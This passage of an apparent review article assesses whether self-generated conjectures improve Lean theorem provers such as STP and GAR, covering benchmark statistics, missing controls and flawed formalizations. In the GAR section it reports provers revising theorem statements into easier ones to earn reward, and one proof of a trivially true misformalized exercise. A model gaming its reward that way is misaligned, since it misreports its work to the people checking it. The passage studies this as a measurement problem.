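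Something like this happens with real provers. InternLM2-StepProver scores 48.8% on miniF2F with one search per problem and 54.5% with 64. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* reports 47.3% and 59.2% for the next model in the series, using the same basic search strategy. The newer model is behind with one search and well ahead with 64, but its searches were also longer, which accounts for an unknown part of the change. On ProofNet, the version of Dong and Ma's prover that did not practise on the benchmarks' validation problems trails DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL by 0.2 points at 128 attempts and leads by 1.1 at 3,200. The first gap is well within the noise, so this looks more like a tie that became a small lead.

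A gain at small *k* can therefore mean that the model proves new problems, or that it needs fewer attempts on problems it could already prove. Suppose training raises the chance of proving some problem from 5% to 50% per attempt. The score at one attempt rises sharply, but the old model already had a 99.9% chance of proving the problem within 128 attempts. The improvement is still useful, since the new model needs about a tenth as many attempts on average.

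A gain that persists at 3,200 attempts is better evidence of new ability, though not conclusive, since the old model might have succeeded with 100,000. A sensible comparison includes both runs' scores over a wide range of *k*. If the control catches up as *k* grows, the conjectures mostly made the prover more reliable, whereas if the gap holds or widens, they probably extended the range of theorems it can prove.

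### What the usual plus-or-minus measures

Prover scores often come with a small margin, such as the ±0.6 points on Dong and Ma's main miniF2F score at 128 attempts. Such margins usually describe how much the score varies when the same model samples new proofs of the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, the uncertainty that arises because the benchmark's makers could have chosen other problems.

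Repeated runs on one benchmark can't reveal data noise, the variation in scores that comes from which questions were chosen. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, so that the margin of error from repetition is zero, a different 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

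The two kinds of noise can differ greatly in size. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* reports a margin on miniF2F that shrinks from ±1.1 points with one search per problem to ±0.1 with 64. On 244 problems, 0.1 points is about a quarter of one problem. That margin may well be accurate for how much the score varies between repeated runs, but we clearly don't know the model's ability at contest mathematics that precisely.

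Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to include the choice of problems. Treat the problems as a random sample from a much larger population of similar ones. If a prover solves a share *s* of *n* problems, the standard error of that share (the typical distance between it and the share for the whole population) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

A score of 60% on miniF2F's 244 problems has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 244) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A score of 20% on ProofNet's 186 test problems has a standard error of 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the miniF2F interval runs from about 54% to 66%. When each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, the formula accounts for randomness in sampling proofs as well as in the choice of problems.

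The claim is that conjectures make provers better at mathematics people write, so the 244 miniF2F problems are a sample of that mathematics, though an imperfect one because nobody drew them at random. Data noise therefore matters, even though people compare provers on exactly these problems. Wang accepts that it is irrelevant if the goal is to solve a particular list.

Even 3.1 points may be too small, because the formula assumes that problems are independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. ProofNet exercises from the same textbook chapter depend on the same mathlib definitions, so a prover may tend to pass or fail them together.

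The wider field has the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

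### Comparing two provers problem by problem

If the standard error of each score is 3.1 points and we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is 3.1 × √2, or about 4.4 points. A gain would have to reach almost 9 points to be distinguishable from chance.

This is too pessimistic, because both provers attempt the same problems. Both usually solve the easy ones and fail on the hard ones, and a problem with the same result for both is no evidence of which prover is better. A paired comparison therefore uses only the problems where the results differ.

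Here is an example with invented data. On miniF2F, the run without conjectures solves 142 problems and the run with conjectures solves 149:

| | Solved with conjectures | Not solved with conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without conjectures | 133 | 9 |
| Not solved without conjectures | 16 | 86 |

(The totals are close to the scores Dong and Ma report for their model after retraining without and with proofs of conjectures. The split into 9 and 16 is made up.)

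The provers disagree on 25 problems. If the conjectures made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 9 or fewer heads in 25 tosses is 0.115. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a two-sided exact *p*-value of about 0.23, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the conjectures had no effect.

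The paired standard error is about 2.0 points, less than half the unpaired figure, but the 95% interval for the gain still runs from roughly −1 to +7 points. With 25 disagreements, *p* falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 18 to 7, a net gain of 11 problems or 4.5 points.

The totals alone don't determine the *p*-value. If the second prover had solved the same 142 problems plus seven more, all seven disagreements would be in its favour and *p* would be 0.016. The gain is 2.9 points in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless the developers publish which problems each prover solved.

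A *p*-value of 0.23 doesn't show that conjectures are useless either, because a test on 244 problems can easily miss a small gain. At the rate of disagreement in the example, it would detect a true gain of 5.7 points 80% of the time. Detecting a 3-point gain as often would take nearly 900 problems. Miller gets a similar figure, 969, from different assumptions.

Nobody can quickly add 650 good problems to miniF2F, so the practical remedy is to sample more proofs. Developers can use the counting formula to estimate each problem's pass@*k* from many proofs, rather than marking it solved or unsolved from one batch, and then compare the two provers' estimates problem by problem. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang is more optimistic, because real models are quite alike.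 On a set of 164 programming problems, only slightly smaller than ProofNet's test set, the difference needed for significance falls from 11 points with independent scores to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Two provers trained from the same base model should be at least as alike as the models in that comparison.

This would take little compute. Ten batches of 32 proofs for each miniF2F problem come to about 78,000 proofs per prover, or about 0.03% of the 241 million that Dong and Ma generated in training. The remaining difficulty is that developers usually make several comparisons. Three benchmarks and two values of *k* give six chances to find a gain. If the tests were independent and there were no real gains, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on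 a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to more than two models, as is needed when a paper tests one system against several controls.

### Variation between training runs

These calculations compare two particular trained models, so they can establish that one prover is better than the other. But the claim about conjectures concerns a training method, whose results vary with the random seed. In self-play, small differences between runs could also build up, since an early conjecture affects what the prover learns, which affects the next reward.

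The only direct way to measure this is to repeat the training. If scores vary between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of σ, and each method gets *r* runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}.$$

If σ is 2 points, which is a guess, the difference between two methods run once each has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a three-point gain is barely larger than the noise. With three runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the same gain is suggestive. If σ were 3.8 points, as in *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, reducing the standard error to about 1.5 points would take 13 runs of each method.

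Bailey and colleagues mention no repeated runs. They fitted a curve to the cumulative solve rate to predict where it would level off, then refitted it 100 times, each time to a random half of the data points. The predicted ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. But all the points came from a single training run, so the 1.1% measures how stable the fitted curve is, not how much results vary between runs. The predicted ceilings are 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it, and that 1.6-point gap could easily be within the variation between runs. The system with the judge was ahead throughout training, but cumulative scores carry over from round to round, so a lucky start could keep it ahead for a long time.

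The obvious reason for the lack of repeats is that one long run can occupy dozens of GPUs. A partial test would need much less computation. Dong and Ma finish by retraining their base model from scratch on the proofs the system has collected, which takes far less computation than collecting them. Repeating only this last step with several seeds, with and without the proofs of conjectures, would show how much of a gain of two or three points comes from the randomness of that step. The test would miss any variation in which conjectures the system invents, so it would give a lower limit on the true variation between runs.

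## STP: the best documented test on held-out problems

Dong and Ma tested the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) on all three human benchmarks. They also ran a shorter version that did not practise on the benchmarks' validation problems, and they retrained the final model without the proofs of its conjectures. The results clearly show that STP's training greatly improved the base model on miniF2F. It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from the conjectures, because Dong and Ma give no benchmark scores for a control that used expert iteration alone and generated as many proofs as STP.

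### How STP chooses its conjectures

In STP, one language model both generates conjectures and tries to prove them, with a different prompt for each task. The conjecture prompt contains a seed statement that the model has already proved, its proof, and one lemma from that proof. For example, if the seed is an inequality whose proof uses the fact that squares are never negative, that fact can be the lemma. The prompt labels the seed an easy theorem and instructs the model to write a hard one.

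The model first learned this format from mathlib. Dong and Ma searched each library file for a lemma followed by two theorems whose proofs both use it, then trained the model to write the second theorem when given the lemma and the first. The conjecturer therefore starts by imitating how human authors follow one theorem with a related one.

Some lemmas, such as the one about squares, appear in a very large number of proofs. STP limits each lemma to a tenth of the prompts so that a few techniques don't dominate. For about half of the seed proofs, it also adds a prompt with a trivial lemma, which doesn't steer the model toward any particular technique.

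STP then selects some of the new conjectures at random for the prover to attempt. A conjecture is used to train the conjecturer only if it meets the pass-rate cut-off of one to eight correct proofs out of 32 and at least one of those proofs uses the lemma from the prompt. A filter for elegance also removes conjectures that are long compared with their shortest proofs.

In the last step, Dong and Ma weight the remaining conjectures so that their mix of topics resembles that of the unproved statements. They did this because, in early experiments, the conjecturer drifted towards algebraic manipulation even when the seeds included number theory.

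To do this, STP measures how alike two statements are by the cosine similarity between the model's internal numerical representations of them, which is high when the representations point in nearly the same direction. The distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between a conjecture *x* and an unproved statement *y* is the negative of this similarity. The Wasserstein distance between two collections is the smallest possible total for turning one into the other, where moving a unit of weight from *x* to *y* adds *d*(*x*, *y*) to the total. STP looks for the weights *P* on the conjectures that minimize the Wasserstein distance to the *m* unproved statements.

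This optimization has a simple solution. Each unproved statement gives its share of the weight, 1/*m*, to the nearest conjecture:

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,y : x \text{ is the conjecture nearest to } y\,\}.$$

Suppose ten conjectures survive the filters, nine about inequalities and one about divisibility, and the 100 unproved statements are 75 inequalities and 25 number theory problems. With equal weights, the divisibility conjecture would make up 10% of the conjecturer's training. If it is the nearest conjecture to all 25 number theory problems, matching raises its share to 25%.

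The practical version adds two rules. A conjecture stops accepting matches once its weight exceeds three times the average, because very large weights could make training unstable. Developers can also give an unproved statement a matching weight of *k*, so that it contributes a full share to each of its *k* nearest conjectures instead of one. The second rule matters for the benchmark results because Dong and Ma later used it to favour the validation problems.

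### Training and retraining the prover

The prover trains on correct proofs from the last three rounds, excluding proofs of any statement or conjecture with a pass rate of 1/2 or more. Each statement or conjecture gets about the same total weight however many proofs it has, and shorter proofs get more weight.

Because its memory covers only three rounds, the prover can forget techniques it learned earlier. Dong and Ma therefore periodically retrain the base model on the correct proofs from all previous rounds and resume self-play from there.

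A similar retraining produces the final model, which is the source of STP's main benchmark scores. Its training data are the initial examples plus up to 16 correct proofs of each statement and conjecture with a pass rate of at most 1/4. Self-play therefore affects the scores only through the proofs it leaves behind, so researchers can remove the conjectures' proofs and retrain.

The main Lean run started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and lasted 48 rounds. It produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, or about 75,000 conjectures and 5 million proofs per round. The total output was 51.3 billion tokens, a little over 200 per proof, so most of the proofs were short.

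### The result on LeanWorkbook

By the end of the run, STP had proved 28.5% of its 89,221 LeanWorkbook statements, or about 25,400. Dong and Ma plot this cumulative solve rate against the number of generated proofs, and STP's curve rises well above expert iteration's. This is good evidence that conjectures help a prover prove more statements from a fixed list, but LeanWorkbook is a training set, not a held-out benchmark.

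The abstract instead compares STP's score with a "previous best result" of 13.2% from expert iteration. That figure comes from *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, which reports 10,880 proved statements and gives the percentage as 13.1. The conference version of Dong and Ma's abstract also has 13.1. The earlier system used a different model, which searched for proofs one step at a time, on a list of about 82,000 statements. STP's score is more than twice as high, but the conjectures are only one of several differences between the two systems.

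Expert iteration can also prove much more than 13% of LeanWorkbook problems. The Goedel-Prover project, which used no conjecturer, released proofs of 29,700 of them in early 2025, compared with STP's 25,400. The two counts may not be comparable, because Dong and Ma had removed repeated translations of the same problem.

Dong and Ma judged 13 of the 20 unproved LeanWorkbook statements they sampled to be unprovable, and so estimate that the best possible solve rate is between 38.7% and 68.5%. Some of these statements fail for reasons that are easy to miss. One inequality includes the term 1/*x*², and Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the right-hand side is too small when *x* = 0. Another statement claims that f(f(x) + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every function *f*, because the original English problem places no condition on *f*.

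Even that range may be too high, because at least two of the seven statements they marked as correct appear to be false. One is that if *a* and *b* are different natural numbers and *a* + *b* divides *a*² + *b*², then *ab* + 4 is at most the fourth power of their greatest common divisor. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 the inequality becomes 4 ≤ 1. The other contains the exponent 1/*n*, where *n* is a natural number. Lean rounds 1/*n* down to 0 when *n* is at least 2, and the inequality then fails at *n* = 3. If only five of the 20 are provable, the central estimate of the ceiling falls from about 54% to 46%, and STP would already have proved roughly 60% of the provable statements.

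### Scores on the held-out benchmarks

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the base model and a version with additional reinforcement learning. The table compares these two with STP at 128 and 3,200 attempts per problem.

| Model | miniF2F, 128 | miniF2F, 3,200 | ProofNet, 128 | ProofNet, 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT (base model) | 50.4 | 53.3 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
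| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 51.6 | 54.9 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| STP without the validation sets | 57.2 | 61.1 | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| STP, full run | 61.2 | 65.0 | 19.5 | 23.9 |

On miniF2F, STP without the validation sets beats its base model by 6.8 points at 128 attempts, or about 17 of the 244 problems. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of problems. It would not be statistically significant only if the two models gave different results on more than about 65 problems, which would be surprising for such closely related models.

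The gap also persists with more sampling. It is 7.8 points at 3,200 attempts, so STP probably extended the range of problems the model can prove, as well as making it more reliable. With 128 attempts, the full run scores higher than the 60.2% that DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning model reaches with 102,400.

The ProofNet results are much weaker. STP without the validation sets beats the base model by 2.1 points, or about four problems, at 128 attempts, and is effectively tied with the reinforcement-learning model. Which of those two scores higher depends on how the reinforcement-learning model is prompted. Xin and colleagues obtained 18.2% by prompting it to explain its reasoning in comments, and 17.5% when it wrote only code, as STP does.

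We'd expect this difference between the benchmarks if STP mostly learned more of what's in LeanWorkbook, since a large proportion of LeanWorkbook's statements are inequalities.

PutnamBench adds very little evidence. STP solved 7 of 644 problems with 128 attempts and 8 with 3,200, while the best earlier result was 6 of 640, from InternLM2.5-StepProver. A difference of two problems could easily be luck. Dong and Ma also give no PutnamBench score for their base model, so we can't tell whether STP's training improved that score. Other provers of similar size did about as well. *Hilbert* (2025), which describes a later proving system, lists 7 solved problems for Goedel-Prover and 10 of 657 for a 7-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover.

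STP's scores were records among whole-proof systems when Dong and Ma published them, but only briefly. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, STP reached 67.6% on miniF2F in March 2025 with 25,600 attempts, and the far larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9% in April with 8,192. Because the two models also differ in size and training, this comparison doesn't show whether STP's conjectures helped. STP's own records were weak evidence that they did, since STP also differed from the systems it beat in ways other than its conjectures.

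Comparing STP with DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning model doesn't isolate the effect of the conjectures, because STP also had much more training. Both started from the same base model, and DeepSeek's was trained further without conjectures. Xin and colleagues used about 4,500 statements for that training, with two styles of prompt per statement and 32 proofs per prompt. One pass through the statements produces about 288,000 proofs, and STP's full run generated more than 800 times as many.

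### What the full run added

The full run scores 4.0 points higher (about ten problems) on miniF2F at 128 attempts than the run without the validation sets, and 1.5 points higher (about three problems) on ProofNet. These gaps do not measure the effect of conjecturing, because both runs used conjectures and several things changed between them.

In the full run, Dong and Ma added the validation halves of miniF2F and ProofNet to the statements that STP tries to prove. These halves contain 244 and 185 problems, and they exclude the test problems but come from the same sources as them. Each validation problem had a matching weight of 1 for the first 24 rounds, like any LeanWorkbook statement, and 128 after that.

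That change must have had a large effect on the conjecturer's training. Dong and Ma don't report how many validation problems were still unproved after 24 rounds, but scores from other systems allow a rough estimate. The best validation scores in *InternLM2.5-StepProver* are 69.6% on miniF2F and 25.4% on ProofNet, which would leave about 74 miniF2F problems and 138 ProofNet problems unproved. LeanWorkbook still had roughly 66,000 unproved statements. The 212 validation problems would therefore account for 0.3% of all matches at a matching weight of 1 and 29% at a weight of 128.

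ProofNet gained less than miniF2F. If steering explained the whole gap between the runs, ProofNet should arguably have gained more, because about two thirds of those extra matches would come from it. But ProofNet may be harder to improve on, since weighting can only promote conjectures that the model has already written and proved, and few of those may resemble topology exercises.

The validation problems could also help more directly, because the prover's proofs of them can enter the final training set. The model then trains on actual contest problems and textbook exercises as well as on conjectures that resemble them.

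The full run was also twice as long, with 48 rounds instead of 24. It is hard to say how much this mattered, but the extra rounds made only a modest difference on LeanWorkbook. An earlier abstract by Dong and Ma reports solving 26.3% of LeanWorkbook with 19.8 billion tokens, and probably describes the shorter run. If so, another 31.5 billion tokens raised the solve rate by 2.2 points. This makes the validation sets a more likely source of the miniF2F gain than the extra rounds, though the statements still unsolved in LeanWorkbook were the hardest ones or false, which could also explain the small gain there.

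Finally, unlike the shorter run, the full run gave less weight to proofs that Lean was slow to check. A preference for fast proofs could help a little on a benchmark with a time limit. Dong and Ma report no runs that change one of these factors at a time, which would be needed to separate their effects.

The run without the validation sets excluded them only from STP's own training. Xin and colleagues had already used both sets to train the base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, as Dong and Ma acknowledge in a footnote. Because the base model had the same exposure, this earlier training can't by itself explain STP's 6.8-point gain over it. It may still have helped STP write conjectures in the style of miniF2F.

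People who cite or test STP may mean either run. The model card for the first public release, Dong and Ma's *STP model Lean*, gives 61.7% on miniF2F and 23.1% on ProofNet at 3,200 attempts. Both figures are close to the shorter run's, and the miniF2F figure is well below the full run's 65.0%.

### Retraining without the conjectures' proofs

Dong and Ma also isolated part of the conjectures' contribution by running the final retraining twice, once with all the proofs collected during self-play and once without the proofs of conjectures. The scores are for 128 attempts.

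| Final training data | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Without proofs of conjectures | 58.3 | 17.4 |
| With proofs of conjectures | 61.2 | 19.5 |
| Difference | 2.9 | 2.1 |

This is the most direct evidence in the STP experiments that proofs of invented statements improve scores on problems written by people. Both models started from the same weights, and the gain appears on both miniF2F (about seven problems) and ProofNet (about four). But the gain is small and each figure comes from a single retraining, so it could well be due to chance.

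The model trained without the conjectures' proofs still benefits from the conjectures, however, so it is not a matched control. For example, the prover might fail on a LeanWorkbook inequality for 20 rounds, learn a new technique from a conjecture, and prove the inequality in round 21. Dong and Ma would then remove the proof that taught the technique but keep the proof of the inequality, which expert iteration might never have found. The retraining experiment therefore misses any benchmark gain that the conjectures produce indirectly, by helping the prover find proofs of ordinary statements to train on.

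A second problem with this comparison could make the conjectures look more useful than they are. Removing their proofs leaves a smaller training set, and Dong and Ma did not replace them with an equal number of other proofs, so the difference of 2.9 points could come from training on more Lean proofs of any kind. Dong and Ma also describe the smaller set as containing only the proved statements from LeanWorkbook, which leaves it unclear whether they kept the proofs of validation problems. If they left those out too, some of the gain is due to those proofs.

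Under some assumptions, these scores put rough limits on the full effect of the conjectures. The base model scores 50.4% on miniF2F, so STP's total gain is 10.8 points. If a matched run of expert iteration had produced no gain, the conjectures would account for all 10.8 points. If that run had found proofs as useful as the ones STP found for ordinary statements, the resulting model would also score 58.3%, and the effect would be 2.9 points. The same reasoning gives a range of 2.1 to 3.6 points on ProofNet.

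The lower limits may be too high. Expert iteration uses all its attempts on the given statements, making 64 at each one per round instead of 32. It might prove fewer statements but find more varied proofs of those it can prove, which could be better training for the benchmark. The control would then score above 58.3%, and the conjectures would add less than 2.9 points.

### The missing control

Dong and Ma's paper compares STP with expert iteration at a matched budget only by cumulative solve rate on LeanWorkbook. None of its tables of held-out results includes that comparison. The main table compares STP with the two DeepSeek models and other teams' systems, and the PutnamBench table has one other whole-proof system and one tree search.

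The same is true of their experiments in Isabelle, which are cleaner in some ways. They started from Llemma-7b, a general mathematical model without DeepSeek's training on the validation sets, and ran for 58 rounds and 300 million proofs. At two points, Dong and Ma stopped conjecturing and continued from the same checkpoint with expert iteration, using the improved version that also samples new proofs of solved statements. STP did better than expert iteration on LeanWorkbook both times. Dong and Ma also show STP's miniF2F score rising gradually during training, but they don't plot expert iteration for comparison, so the rise could have happened without conjectures.

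Dong and Ma could have supplied the missing figure with fairly little extra work. They had already run expert iteration in Lean, so they could have retrained the base model on the proofs it found and tested the result on miniF2F and ProofNet. Bailey and colleagues' later comparison with STP doesn't supply the figure either, because they measured progress on training targets.

The closest substitute is an outside test. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 5,560 problems, from school olympiads to undergraduate courses, and tested several provers on it with 32 attempts per problem. Models translated the problems into Lean, and olympiad medallists checked the translations. The benchmark is nearly 23 times the size of miniF2F's test set, so it can detect much smaller differences.

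| Prover | Further training | FormalMATH, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | none (STP's base model) | 8.97 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | reinforcement learning | 10.18 |
| Goedel-Prover | expert iteration | 13.53 |
| STP | self-play | 13.87 |

STP solves about 270 more of these problems than its base model, which confirms that its improvement extends beyond miniF2F. But Goedel-Prover, which was trained by expert iteration on a large collection of machine-translated human problems, does almost as well. The gap is 0.34 points, or 19 of the 5,560 problems, which is well within the statistical error.

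Yu and colleagues also tested the provers with more attempts on a subset of 425 problems. STP leads Goedel-Prover there by 1.9 points at 32 attempts and by 3.8 at 3,200, so it may be able to prove a somewhat wider range of theorems. Its lead over DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning model on this subset is harder to interpret, because Yu and colleagues used that model's successes and failures to select the problems. On miniF2F, *From Solvers to Research* lists 67.6% for STP and 64.7% for Goedel-Prover, both at 25,600 attempts.

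Goedel-Prover is not a matched control for STP, because it started from an earlier DeepSeek checkpoint and used a different set of problems and a different budget. Still, its scores show that a prover from the same family could get most of the way to STP's results without a conjecturer, given enough translated problems. On this evidence, STP's conjectures may be useful mainly as a substitute for a large supply of human-written problems, with at most a modest advantage over having one.

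## What other conjecture-generating systems report

Dong and Ma's held-out results include no control prover that practiced as much without conjectures. The prover in GAR, a later system, solved seven more miniF2F test problems than such a control, which is encouraging but could easily be luck. The evidence from other systems is weaker still, because their developers used very small tests, changed several things at once or let the generator see the test problem.

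### GAR and its control

*GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), short for generative adversarial reinforcement learning, starts from 793,243 problems in ordinary language from LeanWorkbook and NuminaMath, another large problem collection. Its conjecturer is Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, which combines the ideas in two of these problems to write a harder one. A second model translates the new problem into Lean, and the prover attempts it 16 times.

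Wang and colleagues chose this approach because general models of this size write Lean badly, but the translator can also make mistakes. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, tested a translator from the Kimina family, apparently the one GAR uses, on 300 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and 139 of its translations failed their check. The Lean version of a GAR conjecture may therefore often be a different theorem from the one the conjecturer wrote. The prover can still practise on it, but the conjecturer is then rewarded for a problem it did not write.

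If a share *s* of the 16 proofs is correct and the prover altered the theorem statement in a share *m* of them, the conjecturer's reward is

$$r=(1-s)(1-m)\quad\text{if } s>0,\qquad r=0\quad\text{if } s=0.$$

A conjecture with two correct proofs and four altered statements would earn 0.875 × 0.75, or about 0.66. The second factor is a penalty for altered statements, needed because recent provers reason at length, revise their own work, and sometimes revise the theorem into an easier one. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty from both models, the share of conjectures that the prover altered at least once rose from 43% to 74% within four training steps; with the penalty, it stayed below 40%. In the benchmark tests, Wang and colleagues count a proof of an altered statement as wrong.

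The prover trains only on conjectures with a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/2. Both models learn by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an output for scoring above the average of its group.

Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with 1,024 conjectures per round. That makes about 49,000 proofs, roughly 1/4,900 as many as in STP's full run, although they are much longer because they include the prover's reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained the same prover in three other ways. The scores are for 32 attempts per problem.

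| Further training of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | miniF2F score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.87 | 190 |
| A fixed set of translated human problems | 77.46 | 189 |
| Conjectures from an untrained conjecturer | 77.87 | 190 |
| Harder versions of single problems, not combined pairs | 75.41 | 184 |
| Complete GAR | 80.33 | 196 |

The matched control is the run on a fixed set, which uses the same sampling budget as GAR but trains the prover on machine translations of existing problems. This extra practice did not improve the prover. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of reinforcement learning the prover had already had. Fresh problems from the untrained conjecturer didn't help either, so freshness alone was not enough. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the conjecturer has to learn which problems are the right difficulty before its conjectures are useful.

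These leads are hard to take at face value with so few problems. GAR's lead of seven problems over the fixed-set run would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the fixed-set run solved at most one problem that GAR missed. For its lead of six over the run with an untrained conjecturer, that number would have to be zero. Overlap this close is unlikely, since Lin and colleagues give a margin of ±0.6 points, or one to two problems, for the same prover's score. Each row is also a single training run. The score in the fourth row moved six problems in the wrong direction, so swings of this size may be common.

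The comparison with the untrained conjecturer is also limited to rounds two and three, or about 2,000 conjectures, because GAR's own conjecturer has had no training in the first round.

There is better evidence that the training changed the conjectures. In a run extended to five rounds, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conjectures per round and gave them to the original prover, whose share of correct proofs fell from 29% in the first round to 8% in the last. The prover that had trained alongside the conjecturer still got 22% right. It had clearly learned to prove the kind of statement the conjecturer writes, which is not the same as scoring higher on miniF2F.

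### Answer length and a faulty exercise

GAR's gain could also come from training the prover to reason more briefly, rather than from new mathematics. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 16,384 tokens in both training and testing. Lin and colleagues allowed 30,000 and measured 84.6% for the same prover without GAR training, which is higher than GAR's 80.33%. Some of the prover's failures under the shorter limit are presumably proofs that ran out of tokens, so learning to be brief could raise its score. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the GAR-trained prover does reason more briefly than the original. The fixed-set run gained nothing, which counts against this explanation if that run had the same limit. Testing all the versions at 30,000 tokens would show whether the explanation is right.

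Published miniF2F scores for this prover at 32 attempts range from 77.9% (Wang and colleagues) to 84.6% (Lin and colleagues, who used a copy of the benchmark with some statements repaired). This 6.7-point spread is more than twice GAR's lead over its control.

Wang and colleagues also ran five rounds on a second prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Its miniF2F score rose from 70.49% to 74.18% (nine problems) and its ProofNet score from 22.58% to 25.81% (six problems). Their table shows its PutnamBench score rising from 22 to 24 of 660 problems, but they report a gain of four in the text. They have no control for this prover, so any further training might have produced similar gains. Their headline figure, an average improvement of 4.20% on miniF2F, is relative to the starting scores. The average gain over the two provers is 3.1 percentage points.

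The one solved problem they print in full is a textbook exercise, apparently from ProofNet. In English, it asks for a proof that if *p* is a prime of the form 4*t* + 1, then *a* is a primitive root modulo *p* exactly when −*a* is. The Lean version is:

```
theorem exercise_4_4 {p t : ℕ} (hp0 : p.Prime)
    (hp1 : p = 4*t + 1) (a : ZMod p) :
    IsPrimitiveRoot a p ↔ IsPrimitiveRoot (-a) p
```

In mathlib, `IsPrimitiveRoot a k` means that *k* is the smallest positive exponent for which *a*ᵏ = 1. A primitive root modulo *p* needs *k* = *p* − 1, but the formalized exercise uses *k* = *p*, which no residue satisfies. Modulo 5, for example, *a*⁵ always equals *a*, so *a*⁵ = 1 only when *a* = 1, and in that case the smallest exponent is 1, not 5. Both sides of the equivalence are false for every *a*, so the equivalence is trivially true.

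The GAR-trained prover proved this and the original prover didn't. The informal argument that came with the proof is wrong (it claims that changing the sign of every residue preserves multiplication), but Lean checks only the code. The GAR-trained prover may therefore have solved one of its six extra ProofNet problems without being any better at number theory.

### Small domains and nearby concepts

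*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Minimo, which starts with a randomly initialized model and the axioms of a small domain, such as propositional logic or arithmetic. Most provers start with a language model already trained on a lot of mathematics. Because a random model can't write grammatical statements, Minimo restricts each step of generation to choices that can still lead to a well-formed conjecture. It labels conjectures by how hard they were for the prover and trains the conjecturer to generate conjectures that match a given label, so the system can then prompt it for hard ones.

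Minimo's human test consists of 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, a tutorial that builds up arithmetic from its axioms. The results are success rates at successive checkpoints, shown only as curves. Comparing a prover with its earlier checkpoints is usually weak evidence, but it is more informative here because Minimo is not trained on human problems at any stage, so progress on Kleene's theorems has to come from its own conjectures and proofs. The curves don't show whether the conjecturer needed to learn anything, which a run with a frozen conjecturer would test. The test is also small, and a single level of the Natural Number Game changes the score on that set by ten percentage points.

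*Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* adds a usefulness criterion to Minimo's loop. Its system, UseFor, scores a theorem by whether later proofs reuse it and whether having it available makes other proofs more likely to succeed. A hard but isolated theorem would score badly on both counts, though a reward based only on pass rate could favour it.

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generates conjectures in university-level mathematics without training the conjecturer. The researchers gave files from mathlib to OpenAI's o3 and asked for as many similar theorems as possible, adding new statements to the prompt for up to 15 rounds. From 40 files they obtained 12,289 conjectures, of which 10,950 were valid Lean. Of the valid conjectures, 4,130 were new, and an automatic tactic failed to prove 3,776 of those. o3 was still producing new conjectures from 25 of the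 files when it reached the round limit.

To test whether such conjectures help with training, Onda and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 192 of them about the interior and closure of sets in topology. They used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. After ten passes through the data, they added 121 conjectures about semi-open sets (sets contained in the closure of their interior) and trained for 24 more passes. They then tested the prover on 14 conjectures about alpha-open sets, a related notion, with 128 attempts at each.

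| Training | Correct proofs, 192 training conjectures | Conjectures proved | Correct proofs, 14 alpha-open conjectures | Conjectures proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 47 | 26.0% | 9 |
| 1 pass | 9.4% | 48 | 24.7% | 9 |
| 10 passes | 14.9% | 49 | 25.3% | 8 |
| 10 + 24 passes | 21.6% | 50 | 29.9% | 9 |

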